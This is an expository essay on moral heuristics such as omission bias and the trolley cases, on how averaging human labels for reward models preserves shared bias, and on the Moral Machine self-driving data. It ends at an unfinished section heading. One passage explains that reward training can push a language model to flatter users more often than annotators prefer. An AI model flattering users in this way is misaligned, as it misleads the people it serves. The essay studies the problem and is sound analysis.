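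Another explanation is "if only" thinking. People find it easier to imagine not doing something they did than doing something they didn't, so they may react more strongly to a bad result when it follows from an act. Baron and Ritov asked 62 students about two investors who made the same profit and missed the same larger profit. Sixty-eight percent thought the investor who had kept his shares would feel better than the one who had switched. But in the tennis experiment and a similar story about a car accident, Jamison and colleagues found slightly higher ratings of regret for inaction, so regret does not explain why people judged the harmful acts more severely.

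Loss aversion may also contribute, because a parent may count a death from the vaccine as a loss and a death that the vaccine prevents as a gain. Omission bias fell sharply when participants learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway. But loss aversion cannot explain why some people accept no risk from the vaccine, unless they give gains no weight.

In 1998 the philosopher Tamara Horowitz used the same idea to challenge an argument by Warren Quinn. Suppose a rescuer can save either five people from drowning or one person somewhere else. Most people think he may leave the one. But if he can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road, most people think he may not do so. Quinn took these judgments as evidence that killing is morally different from letting die. Horowitz suggested that people regard the person left behind as already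 lost, so that not saving him is only a missed gain, but regard the person on the road as alive, so that killing him is a loss.

Frances Kamm, a philosopher who defends the distinction between harming and not aiding, replied that it does not coincide with the distinction between losses and missed gains. A drowning man whom nobody rescues loses his life, just as the man on the road does. Baron and Ritov found little evidence that omission bias is greater for losses than for gains, which gives her some support. Horowitz could answer that people's judgments depend on the baseline they imagine, as in the disease problem. But she would then have to explain why people imagine the drowning man as already dead and the man on the road as alive. The obvious reason is that the man on the road will live if the rescuer does nothing, and that reason relies on the distinction she wanted to explain away.

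### Moving the trolley or moving the man

The agent kills by acting in both the switch case and the footbridge case, so omission bias alone can't explain why people treat them differently. It would lead people to reject diverting the trolley as well as pushing the man.

Sunstein thought there was no difference in principle. He argued that it is good that people find it abhorrent to throw anyone to his death, but that this reaction misfires in a case that philosophers have cleverly designed. Kahneman thought the reaction reflected a rule against direct physical violence towards innocent people, which becomes stricter as the violence becomes more physical. He did not consider the rule sensible, yet he told Voorhoeve that he could not imagine blaming anyone for refusing to push.

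Waldmann and Dieterich proposed in 2007 that the difference lies in people's attention. People who imagine redirecting the trolley concentrate on the trolley, and all the possible victims are in the background, where they are easy to count. If they imagine moving the man instead, they concentrate on him and give less weight to the five. Waldmann and Dieterich called this intervention myopia. Bruers reports that their participants rated intervening on the trolley at 4.8 and intervening on the man at 3.7, on a scale from 1 (certainly not permitted) to 6 (certainly permitted).

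Bruers uses this finding to argue that the difference is an illusion. In his version of the switch case, the side track loops back to the main line, and the trolley would still kill the five if a heavy man on the loop did not stop it. An agent who diverts the trolley therefore uses the man's body just as much as one who pushes him. In a survey that Bruers cites, about 50 percent approved of diverting the trolley and about 10 percent approved of pushing the man.

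Bruers then applies the two tests he used on the Müller-Lyer lines. Just as the ruler keeps its length, the man keeps his moral status and his rights whether or not the trolley has passed the junction. For the second test, Bruers mentally erases the tracks and all other surroundings, as he covered the arrowheads, leaving a trolley and a man in empty space. In one case the trolley moves towards the man, and in the other the man moves towards the trolley. Bruers considers the two collisions equivalent because there are no surroundings to determine which of them is moving.

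These tests make it hard to justify treating his two cases differently, although they don't show which judgment to give up. They don't extend to the standard switch case. The man's death does nothing to save the five there, because they would survive even if the side track were empty. Erasing the surroundings also removes the five, so the difference between killing a man to stop a trolley and killing a man who happens to be in its way is lost.

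### Using a person as a means

Voorhoeve thinks that difference matters. He suggested that an agent may sometimes pursue a greater good even if it causes a lesser harm as a side effect, but may not harm innocent people without their consent as a means to other people's ends. Kahneman suspected that this principle just restates a feeling about causes. Moving a man towards a train feels more like killing him than moving the train towards him does, and Kahneman did not find that feeling morally compelling.

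Voorhoeve's trapdoor case helps separate the explanations. The academics in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment rated it halfway between pushing the man and flipping the switch, so removing the physical contact halved the difference between their ratings of those two cases. Voorhoeve's principle could explain the remaining half, but so could Waldmann and Dieterich's account, because the trapdoor moves the victim rather than the trolley.

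Bruers's loop helps with this second problem because the agent uses the man but moves only the trolley. About five times as many people approve of diverting the trolley onto the loop as approve of pushing, even though both use the man, which suggests that the principle about means isn't the only factor. The loop and the ordinary switch both move only the trolley, but only about half of people approve of the loop, while far more than half accepted the switch in the experiment by Lanteri and colleagues. This suggests that the point of intervention isn't the only factor either, though the comparison is rough because the surveys differed in their participants and questions.

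People also judge harm used as a means differently from harm caused as a side effect. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* combines 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants and reports an average difference of 0.87 standard deviations between the two kinds of judgment. Some studies found no difference, especially when the harm did not involve personal contact.

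A judgment can fit a principle without the principle being the reason for it. Kamm describes imagining a case vividly until one factor stands out as the source of her judgment. Kahneman compared her confidence to that of people told under hypnosis to open a window when someone claps, who later do so and explain that the room felt warm. Voorhoeve answered that philosophers also check whether the supposed reason determines their judgments in other cases. The trapdoor and loop cases are checks of this kind, and they do guard against invented reasons. But they can't show whether a judgment should depend on the factor they identify.

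### Duty as a shortcut

In 2013 Sunstein suggested that deontology as a whole might be a heuristic. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as torture, are wrong even when they would have good consequences, while consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. Sunstein's suggestion was that deontological prohibitions might usually lead to good consequences, and that people then follow them even when they do not.

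Some evidence about the brain fits this idea. Patients with damage to a region needed for emotions such as guilt and compassion are unusually willing to push the man. In an imaging study by Cushman and colleagues, the people who distinguished least between harmful acts and harmful omissions showed the most activity in a network associated with deliberate control when they judged omissions. They may have been overriding an automatic leniency toward omissions, although brain images alone cannot establish cause. Sunstein also relied on experiments with distraction and warm-up puzzles, but such experiments have since shown almost no effect on average. He acknowledged that the evidence does not cover most of what deontologists defend, such as freedom of speech and the ban on slavery.

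Sunstein had already conceded that opponents can also turn the charge against utilitarianism. He imagined two new human species, emotional deontologists called Kantians and calculating consequentialists called Benthamites, to show why psychology cannot settle the matter. Examining their brains would not reveal which species was right. If a Benthamite wrote a powerful essay defending Kantianism, the others would have to answer its arguments.

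Singer had objected that Sunstein's earlier work took this kind of neutrality too far. Deontologists have long attacked utilitarianism with cases where it conflicts with common intuitions, so evidence that intuitions misfire weakens their case more than the utilitarian one. Singer is right about arguments that rest only on intuition. But utilitarians also need starting points, such as the conviction that everyone's welfare counts equally, and they would have to show that these come from a better source.

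Ritov's objection about punishment, that Sunstein had confused unconscious influences with deliberate rules, applies to deontology in general. Her evidence in *Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules* (2005) included protected values, which people refuse to trade for anything else. Someone who holds the survival of species as a protected value may refuse to cause the extinction of one species to save five, even after reading exactly what will happen. Someone who cares just as much about species surviving, but doesn't hold it as a protected value, would choose to save the five. Ritov and Baron ran three experiments for *Protected values and omission bias* and found that people with protected values showed more omission bias.

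Sunstein replied that many of these rules are still best seen as shortcuts. Some may well have begun that way, but people can endorse a rule on reflection wherever it came from. A person who does so believes that the act is wrong as well as feeling that it is, unlike someone who sees two lines as unequal while knowing that they are equal. He may still be mistaken, but as Sunstein concluded, showing this takes a moral argument. Such an argument is available against the parent who refuses the safer option, because she wants her child to live. Experiments have shown how most people judge the footbridge case and have identified some of the causes, but the arguments that this judgment is mistaken depend on moral premises that its defenders reject.

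## Shared bias and random noise when many people's judgments are averaged

A model trained on people's verdicts about the footbridge case usually receives only those verdicts, without philosophers' arguments about whether most people misjudge the case. Developers who want an AI system to behave acceptably often train such a value model to predict what people will judge right, better or preferable. It learns from labels, which are recorded human judgments or choices. The most common kind is a reward model, which learns to predict which of two language model answers annotators will choose as better. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

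Any one label may reflect a bad mood or a misread question, so developers collect many. This removes some errors and leaves others untouched.

### Averaging ratings

Suppose people rate how wrong an act is on a ten-point scale, and each label is the right answer, plus a bias b that everyone shares, plus an individual error. The individual errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of s. When researchers average n labels, the individual errors partly cancel and their variance shrinks to s²/n, but the bias stays the same size:

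expected squared error = b² + s²/n

Nesterak quotes Kahneman on the version for single judgments in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. Kahneman called the equation "completely trivial" but extremely important, because it puts bias and noise on the same footing. They do not stay on the same footing as labels accumulate. If b is 1 and s is 2, the results are as follows, where the typical error is the square root of the expected squared error:

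| Labels averaged | Squared error from bias | Squared error from noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0004 | 1.00 |

Noise causes most of the error in a single label, but bias causes as much as noise when four labels are averaged, and nearly all of the error when a hundred are. Adding another 9,900 labels barely reduces the error, but it makes the average look much more accurate than it is. A researcher who judged accuracy from the scatter of the labels would report a margin of about 0.04 points either way around an answer that is wrong by a full point.

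Errors can survive averaging even if they differ from person to person. If the individual errors of any two annotators have a correlation of 0.1, averaging a hundred labels reduces error only about as much as averaging nine independent ones, and no number of labels will bring the typical error from this source below 0.63. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could make errors correlated in this way. Annotators who spend weeks on distressing material under the same employer might all start to prefer more soothing answers. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test and does not show that it happens.

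### Counting votes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a similar result about majority votes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter independently has the same probability of choosing the right one. Adding voters then makes the majority more likely to choose whichever answer each voter is more likely to choose. If each voter has a 0.55 probability of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9 percent of the time. If the probability is 0.45, the figures are about 16 percent and less than 0.1 percent.

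Voters who never speak to each other can still make correlated errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that shared evidence, a shared language or even a hot room can push many of them the same way. A moral heuristic that most people use would have the same effect. People may also be reliable on most questions but unreliable on those where the heuristic misfires. Suppose that each person has a 60 percent chance of being right on 80 questions out of a hundred, and a 40 percent chance on the other 20. On average people are right 56 percent of the time, so someone who applied Condorcet's theorem carelessly would predict that a huge crowd is almost never wrong. In fact the crowd would get the 80 questions right and the 20 wrong. That is still much better than one person would do, but a record of only the majority's answers would omit the 40 percent who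 were right about those 20 questions.

Reward models usually learn from the share of votes, not just the winner. In the standard method, the difference between two answers' scores approaches the logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer one to the other. If 60 percent prefer an answer because it flatters the user, the difference approaches 0.41, and more labels only make that estimate more precise. Sharma and colleagues, whose work Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review, found that people are in fact more likely to prefer responses that match a user's views. A language model that developers then train to earn high scores may flatter users far more than 60 percent of the time, because flattery raises the score whenever other things are equal.

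Both calculations need a right answer to be specified in advance. For a parent deciding about a flu vaccine, the benchmark can be the parent's own aim of keeping the child alive. In the footbridge case, a utilitarian who thinks it right to push will conclude that the labels contain a large shared bias, while someone who agrees with the majority will conclude that the same labels contain none. Condorcet's theorem would work with a standard that a society has already settled on, even if no moral facts hold independently of all human opinion, but that standard has to exist before the vote.

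Noise is easier to measure than bias because measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Kahneman recommended a "noise audit", in which an organisation gives many employees the same case and measures how much their answers vary. Executives at one insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the actual figure was about 55 percent. The audit would not have revealed a shared bias, such as all the underwriters charging the same excessive premium.

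### Fixed and random wording

The same human weakness can enter a dataset as bias or as noise, depending on how researchers ask their questions. In the disease problem, about 72 percent of people would choose the certain option if everyone read the wording about lives saved, and about 22 percent would if everyone read the wording about deaths, however many people took part. If a coin toss decided which wording each person read, the total would be about 47 percent. With 10,000 people, that figure would vary by only about half a percentage point from one survey to the next.

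The figure of 47 percent is stable but not necessarily correct, because it depends on how often each wording appears. If three-quarters of people read the wording about lives saved, the figure rises to nearly 60 percent and becomes a majority. Nothing about the disease makes an even split between the wordings the right one, even though it treats them equally.

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* says that randomising the order of questions spreads the bias around without eliminating it. It also reports that in 2005, 51 percent of Americans favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44 percent favoured letting them assist such patients "in committing suicide". Averaging the two results would turn a narrow majority into a minority, although some respondents may have thought that the word "suicide" raised a relevant moral consideration.

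Randomising also works only on the features that researchers vary. *Using Randomization to Learn About Framing Effects on LGBTQ Rights Questions* (Greenberg, Huff and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey of 1,100 Americans that accidentally asked twice whether a small business owner should be able to refuse to serve gay and lesbian people on religious grounds. In a set of questions about gay and transgender rights, 38 percent said yes. In a later set about refusing service to various groups, including Jews, Muslims and African Americans, 30 percent did. Across the two sets, 29 percent of respondents gave inconsistent answers. The researchers had randomised the order within each set but kept each set's theme fixed, so the theme's influence remained in the totals.

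When the question came first in its set, the figures were 42 and 40 percent. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that these may be the best unbiased estimates, because no earlier question in the set had framed the issue. But someone who has just thought about a shop that turns away Jews may have noticed a relevant comparison, which would make the later answer better informed.

Randomizing the wording has another limitation when the labels are used to train a model instead of being averaged in a survey. The model's input usually includes the wording, so the model can learn to predict 72 percent for one description and 22 percent for the other, which would reproduce the framing effect instead of averaging it out. Randomizing the question order does turn order effects into noise, because the input normally leaves out the previous question. To remove the effect of wording as well, developers would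 have to choose one answer for equivalent descriptions and train the model to give it.

### What disagreement reveals

Developers usually check label quality by looking for disagreement. One common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the observed disagreement with the amount expected by chance. As *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) explains, it equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Annotators who all make the same mistake therefore score 1. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) compares this to using a bathroom scale to measure height, where repeating the measurement makes it more reliable but the scale still measures weight.

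When annotators disagree, the most common remedy is a majority vote, which, as *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) notes, fails once wrong labels dominate. A more sophisticated method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in a patient's record when nobody knows the true entry. In outline, the method works like this:

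1. Take a provisional answer to every question, for example from a majority vote.
2. Estimate how often each annotator gives each response when the provisional answer is yes, and when it is no.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to annotators who seem accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Dawid and Skene's method can recover the truth much better than counting votes. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a mixture of expert and mediocre annotators, with three labels for each item. Majority voting recovered 85.4 percent of the correct labels, and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.7 percent. When annotators made more mistakes on one category than on the other, majority voting fell to 79.4 percent, but Dawid and Skene's method still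 recovered 88.1 percent because it estimates a separate error rate for each category.

The method works because annotators make different mistakes, and it can do harm when they make the same one. Suppose that nine annotators out of ten would refuse a vaccine that is less dangerous than the flu it prevents, and the tenth compares the two risks and accepts it. The method rates the nine as accurate and the tenth as prone to error, and then gives the tenth person's labels less weight on other questions too. The labels alone cannot correct this, because yes-or-no labels from annotators who are right 90 percent of the time look exactly like labels from annotators who are wrong 90 percent of the time, with all the true answers reversed. The method arrives at the first interpretation because it starts by taking the majority's answers as correct.

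Developers can also check whether one person's ratings are consistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets in which the same people had rated identical or very similar items. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another saw two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The requests differed only in wording, but the annotator rated the harmfulness of one at 100 and the other at 0. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, about 17 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

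These inconsistencies affected the results. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. One possible reason is that the scale has ends. Someone who answers at random on a scale from 0 to 100 averages 50. If careful annotators would average 80 and a fifth of them are replaced by people who guess, the expected average falls to 74, however many people take part.

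With four careful annotators for every one who guesses, the average would be 74. The link may also run the other way, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. So the result does not show that the stricter ratings are correct. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models. They also note that consistency checks miss anyone who misreads the question the same way every time, such as someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

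Researchers need evidence other than agreement to detect an error that everyone shares. They can include questions whose answers they already know, if there are any. They can also ask the same question in two ways and compare the results, which will differ if the wording sways everyone in the same direction. This would reveal the effect of wording in the disease problem, but not any error in a judgment as stable as the one about the footbridge.

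### Groups that disagree

Disagreement can also reflect different values. Suppose half of the annotators rate an act at 20 out of 100, the other half rate it at 80, and none would change their rating after long reflection. The average is 50, which no annotator believes is right, and collecting more labels only brings the result closer to 50. If the first group made up 70 percent of the annotators, the average would be 38, so the result depends partly on who is recruited.

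Developers still have practical reasons to treat disagreement as a defect. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on conflicting preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as text formatting, so its developers tried to avoid such conflicts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the proportion of noisy labels in several public datasets ranges from 1.4 percent to nearly 48 percent. Almost half of a dataset's labels are unlikely to be slips, and some may record what a minority really prefers. The dataset with 1.4 percent noise could still contain any amount of shared bias.

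Other researchers preserve the disagreement among annotators. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition whose two tasks are to predict how a group's labels will divide and to predict which label a particular annotator will choose. Such models preserve minority views that a majority vote would erase. But they do not correct errors, because a model that accurately predicts a 72 to 28 split has also learned any effect the wording had on that split.

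It is often unclear how much of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were. People with more experience of abuse online gave higher ratings, and men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But these and other traits explained only 2.3 percent of the variation, or 6.9 percent when the analysis included combinations of traits. Li and colleagues treat the disagreement as a sign of differing perspectives, while Ghafouri and colleagues used the same ratings as evidence that many annotators lack stable preferences. Both can be partly right, and the only way to tell how much each explains is to ask the same people the same questions again.

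Some differences may never reach the data because annotators can choose only from the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences in values within each country. When a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", for example, some people prefer a reply that draws on religious faith and others prefer a secular one. But when language models generated sets of four candidate replies to everyday requests, only 15 percent of the sets included a reply that reflected traditional values. Asking a model for four responses that represent diverse values raised this to 60 percent. Without such a change, recruiting more religious annotators would help little, because they would still have to choose among secular replies.

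Training a separate model for each group avoids averaging the groups' values together, but leaves each model with fewer labels. If a hundred labels with a standard deviation of 2 points are divided equally among ten groups, the average for one group has an expected squared error of 0.4 from noise, compared with 0.04 for the average of all hundred. If the group's true view differs from the true overall average by half a point, the average of all hundred labels is still the better estimate of the group's view, with an expected squared error of 0.29, but if the difference is a full point, the average of the group's own ten labels is better.

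Dividing people into groups also raises the question of who decides what counts as a bias. In Pizarro and Uhlmann's account, the liberal managers thought it was a mistake to punish according to results, while the conservative managers thought it was proper. A developer who removed the influence of results from everyone's labels would be correcting the liberals by their own standard but imposing that standard on the conservatives. Training a separate model for each group lets each apply its own standard, but it cannot expose a mistake that all the groups make. Separate models for men and women, or for rich and poor, would learn nearly the same ranking of the Texas punitive-damages cases. A retributivist would call that ranking a shared value, while an economist concerned with deterrence might call it a shared error.

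## The Moral Machine data on autonomous vehicles

Between June 2016 and December 2017, about 2.3 million people visited the Moral Machine website and chose whom a self-driving car should kill. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.6 million of these decisions, from 233 countries and territories. With this many labels, the errors that matter are those shared by users or introduced by the website's design.

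### Thirteen crashes

In every dilemma, a car's brakes have failed, and the car can either stay on course or swerve. Users saw a picture of each outcome and clicked on the one they preferred. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a girl, a pregnant woman, a male executive, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

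Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, two for each, and the other was entirely random. The software also varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. That makes nine attributes and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

To estimate the effect of each attribute, Awad and colleagues compared how often users spared characters who had it with how often they spared characters who lacked it, averaging over everything else in the scene. The difference for age was 0.49. Every dilemma about age set a younger group against an older one, so the two rates must add up to 1. Users therefore spared the younger group about 75 percent of the time and the older group about 25 percent. The attributes, from the strongest effect to the weakest, were these:

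| Attribute | Whom users tended to spare |
|---|---|
| Species | Humans rather than pets |
| Number | The larger group |
| Age | The younger group |
| Law | People crossing legally |
| Social status | Executives rather than homeless people |
| Fitness | Fit people rather than large people |
| Sex | Women rather than men |
| Position | Pedestrians rather than passengers |
| Intervention | Whoever survives if the car stays on course |

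Users were also less willing to spare a criminal than a dog.

The preference for leaving the car on its course was only 0.06, or about 53 percent to 47. This is surprisingly weak, given how strongly people object to harmful acts in other experiments. One possible reason is that users had to click to choose either fatal outcome, so neither choice felt like doing nothing, much as in Kusev and colleagues' version of the switch case.

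The ranking also depends on how the researchers paired the groups. They almost never asked users to choose between two groups of men or two groups of old people. Awad and colleagues expected that giving such dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, status, fitness and sex, because when both groups are men, half of the men survive whatever users think about sex. The effect of staying on course would grow, since users would have fewer other differences to consider.

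Preferences also varied between countries, and a statistical analysis grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 users into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preferences for sparing young and high-status people were weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern. Users in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

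Users in countries with greater income inequality more strongly favoured executives over homeless people. Awad and colleagues suggest that regularly encountering inequality may influence people's moral preferences. If so, the labels partly reflect the societies users live in, which some users may not approve of.

### What the pictures showed and left out

Users knew exactly who would die. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this certainty is technologically unrealistic, but the experiment would have been unmanageable without it. A real car would more often have to choose between, say, a small risk to a cyclist and a larger one to its passenger. The data contain no probabilities, so we cannot tell whether users would neglect them, and a model trained on the data has no examples of how to weigh a risk.

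The pictures also gave users information that a car would not have, such as whether a pedestrian was a criminal. When two groups differed mainly in sex or status, users who had to choose were likely to base their choice on that difference. This makes the experiment good at detecting slight preferences, but it does not show that users would have considered sex or status unprompted.

The users were self-selected, and most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. Of those who gave their details, 27 percent were women. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the national population, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. Men and women, rich and poor, and conservatives and progressives all leaned the same way on every attribute. Reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits,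 such as an interest in driverless cars. But if favouring fit people is a mistake, recruiting more women or older people would probably not have removed it.

### Equal treatment as a third option

Users of the Moral Machine could not answer that the car should ignore sex. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler questions. About half had to choose between two policies, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men, and 87.7 percent of them preferred to save women. The others could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9 percent did.

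The two results are compatible, because someone can want the car to ignore sex and still pick the woman when forced to choose. But a value model trained on the forced choices receives only the picks. With the standard method for reward models, its score for saving the woman would exceed its score for saving the man by about 2, the natural logarithm of the odds of 87.7 to 12.3. The model would learn a strong preference for saving the woman, although only about one person in fifty wanted the car to act on that preference.

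In their reply, Awad and colleagues objected that the wording favoured equality because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They suggested that an equally accurate third option would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tested a third option that mentioned killing, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. This wording reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6 percent still wanted the car to ignore sex, 88.8 percent fitness and 84.7 percent status. The exception was the question about the law, on which 53.1 percent now preferred to spare people who obeyed it.

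Awad and colleagues also let users set a slider for each attribute after the 13 dilemmas, with equal treatment at the midpoint, and 585,531 users adjusted at least one. The midpoint was the most common setting for sex, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and staying on course, but not for species, number, age or law. The sliders clearly differed from the choices only on status, where users had favoured executives in the dilemmas but mostly chose equal treatment on the slider. Each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference from the dilemmas, which may have kept some answers close to that estimate, but the pattern was the same among users who had moved that slider.

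The preference for high-status people is therefore the best candidate for an error in these data. Both research teams found that people themselves reject the influence of status, as Pizarro and Uhlmann's condition requires. Age is much harder to classify. About 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and the elderly treated equally, whereas users of the sliders still favoured the young. The questions differed in wording, format and participants, so the disagreement may come from the methods, or people may not have a settled view.

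### The German rule against choosing by personal features

Awad and colleagues compare their results with the rules for such crashes that a German ethics commission on automated driving proposed in 2017. The commission put human life before animal life, as the users did. It left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, which the users strongly favoured. It rejected any distinction based on personal features, including age, and so ruled out sparing the young over the old, one of the three strongest preferences in the data.

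Moral Machine users picked the better outcome of a single crash, while the commission was writing a rule that had to apply to every car and be acceptable to everyone on the road, including old people, who would learn of any rule that gave their lives lower priority. Bigman and Gray asked people how they wanted cars to be programmed, and the answers came closer to the German rule. This is some reason to think the clash arises partly from how the Moral Machine's question was framed.

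It does not prove that the users were wrong about age. A person can think about the question as carefully as any commission and still believe that a child who dies loses more than an old person does. Awad and colleagues warned that a government which gives children no priority will have to explain why, and will face a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child, but they did not argue that governments must follow public opinion.

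### A vote among 1.3 million models

Some researchers wanted to use the data to make decisions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, took 18.3 million answers from 1.3 million users and proceeded in four steps:

1. Collect each user's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model of that user's preferences, with a weight for each of 23 features, such as the number of girls in the group or whether it is crossing illegally.
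3. Average the weights of all the users to obtain a single summary model.
4. In a new crash, choose the outcome that scores highest in the summary model.

The model scores an outcome by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding the results. If β stands for a user's weights, and X and Z for the features of two outcomes, the modeled probability that the user chooses X over Z is Φ(β·(X − Z)). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the probability is one half when the scores are equal and close to 1 when X scores much higher. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the summary model's highest-scoring outcome is a winner under many common voting rules applied to that model's preferences, so nobody has to decide which of those rules is best.

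The summary model agreed with a vote among the individual users' models on 98.2 percent of 3,000 two-option test dilemmas, so averaging the weights loses little compared with holding the vote. This result doesn't show how well the models predict users' choices. They probably predict them poorly, because each user gave only about 14 answers from which to estimate 23 weights. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) gives this shortage of answers as a reason for fitting one model per country instead, and *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also treats each country as a single voter.

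Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the noise from careless or badly informed users to cancel out. They quote an earlier proposal by Conitzer and colleagues, who hoped that combining many people's views would wash out "idiosyncratic moral mistakes". Mistakes that users share would remain, and the last step can make them worse. Suppose nine users in ten are indifferent between sparing an executive and a homeless person, and the tenth user's model gives the executive an advantage of 0.5. That user would choose the executive about 69 percent of the time, and all the users together about 52 percent. The summary model gives the executive an advantage of only 0.05, but the car chooses the option with the higher score, so it would save the executive in every crash that was otherwise equal.

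Averaging can also hide disagreement. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes two people who both want fewer deaths, but one would rather sacrifice pedestrians and the other passengers. If these opposing preferences are equally strong, they cancel out in the summary model.

Noothigattu's team did not try to discover how people reach their judgments, and the system cannot distinguish a heuristic from a considered value. The team did ask whether sex and profession should count at all, and proposed adding legal or ethical principles that would override the vote. One such principle could be a ban on using personal features, but it would have to come from outside the data.

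### Regularities that a simple theory misses

A model that adds up a weight for each feature cannot represent a rule that applies only to certain combinations of features. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) looked for such rules in 15.2 million decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians to save. They began with simple theories of how people choose and compared them with a neural network that could learn any pattern in the data.

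| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| A value for each type of character | 71.9% |
| Values and penalties together | 75.6% |
| The same, with rules found by using the network | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Estimated upper limit | 80.4% |

The upper limit is well below 100 percent because people faced with the same dilemma choose differently.

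Agrawal and colleagues looked for the dilemmas where the simple theory's predictions differed most from the network's. They used the network's predictions instead of the raw answers because the theory's largest errors against the raw answers often came from bad data. In one dilemma, 99.4 percent of 649 answers favored killing four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, the share was between 11 and 26 percent. The network, which was trained on all of these dilemmas, predicted 17 percent for the first.

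The comparison showed that people usually saved a human rather than an animal even when the human was crossing illegally and the car had to swerve. The simple theory had added up the two penalties and often predicted the opposite. People seemed to be following a rule, humans before animals, that the other considerations did not outweigh. After several rounds of such corrections, the researchers tested three subtler patterns in new experiments:

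- People spared criminals 11 to 28 percent less often than other humans when the alternative was to spare a dog.
- They made allowances for children who crossed illegally by themselves, but fewer when an adult was crossing with them. Three of the four predicted differences appeared.
- When there was no crossing signal, people treated a woman or an athlete in the car's path as halfway between a law-abiding pedestrian and a jaywalker. They treated a man or a large person almost as harshly as a jaywalker.

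The last of these would be an error by almost anyone's standards if, as Agrawal and colleagues suggest, people first decide whom they want to save and then interpret the missing signal to fit that preference. The allowance for children looks more like a sound principle, since the law also excuses children who do not understand that they are doing wrong. The researchers call the treatment of criminals dehumanisation, but some people may believe on reflection that criminals have forfeited part of their claim to protection.

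The network learned all three patterns in the same way, from labels that did not indicate which were mistakes. A developer would hardly notice the patterns from the network's accuracy, because everything it learned beyond the simple theory raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, and tried to locate such preferences inside it. The model reached 77 percent accuracy. Adding a pregnant woman to a group raised the model's probability of saving that group by 12 percentage points, while adding a criminal lowered it by 10 and a homeless person by 4. The effect of being a criminal seemed to arise in the first of the model's two layers, and Goel and colleagues suggest that developers could correct a bias by altering the part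 responsible. But the five "biases" they traced include the preference for humans over animals, which few people would want to correct, so developers would still have to decide which preferences to remove.

### Language models and the human average

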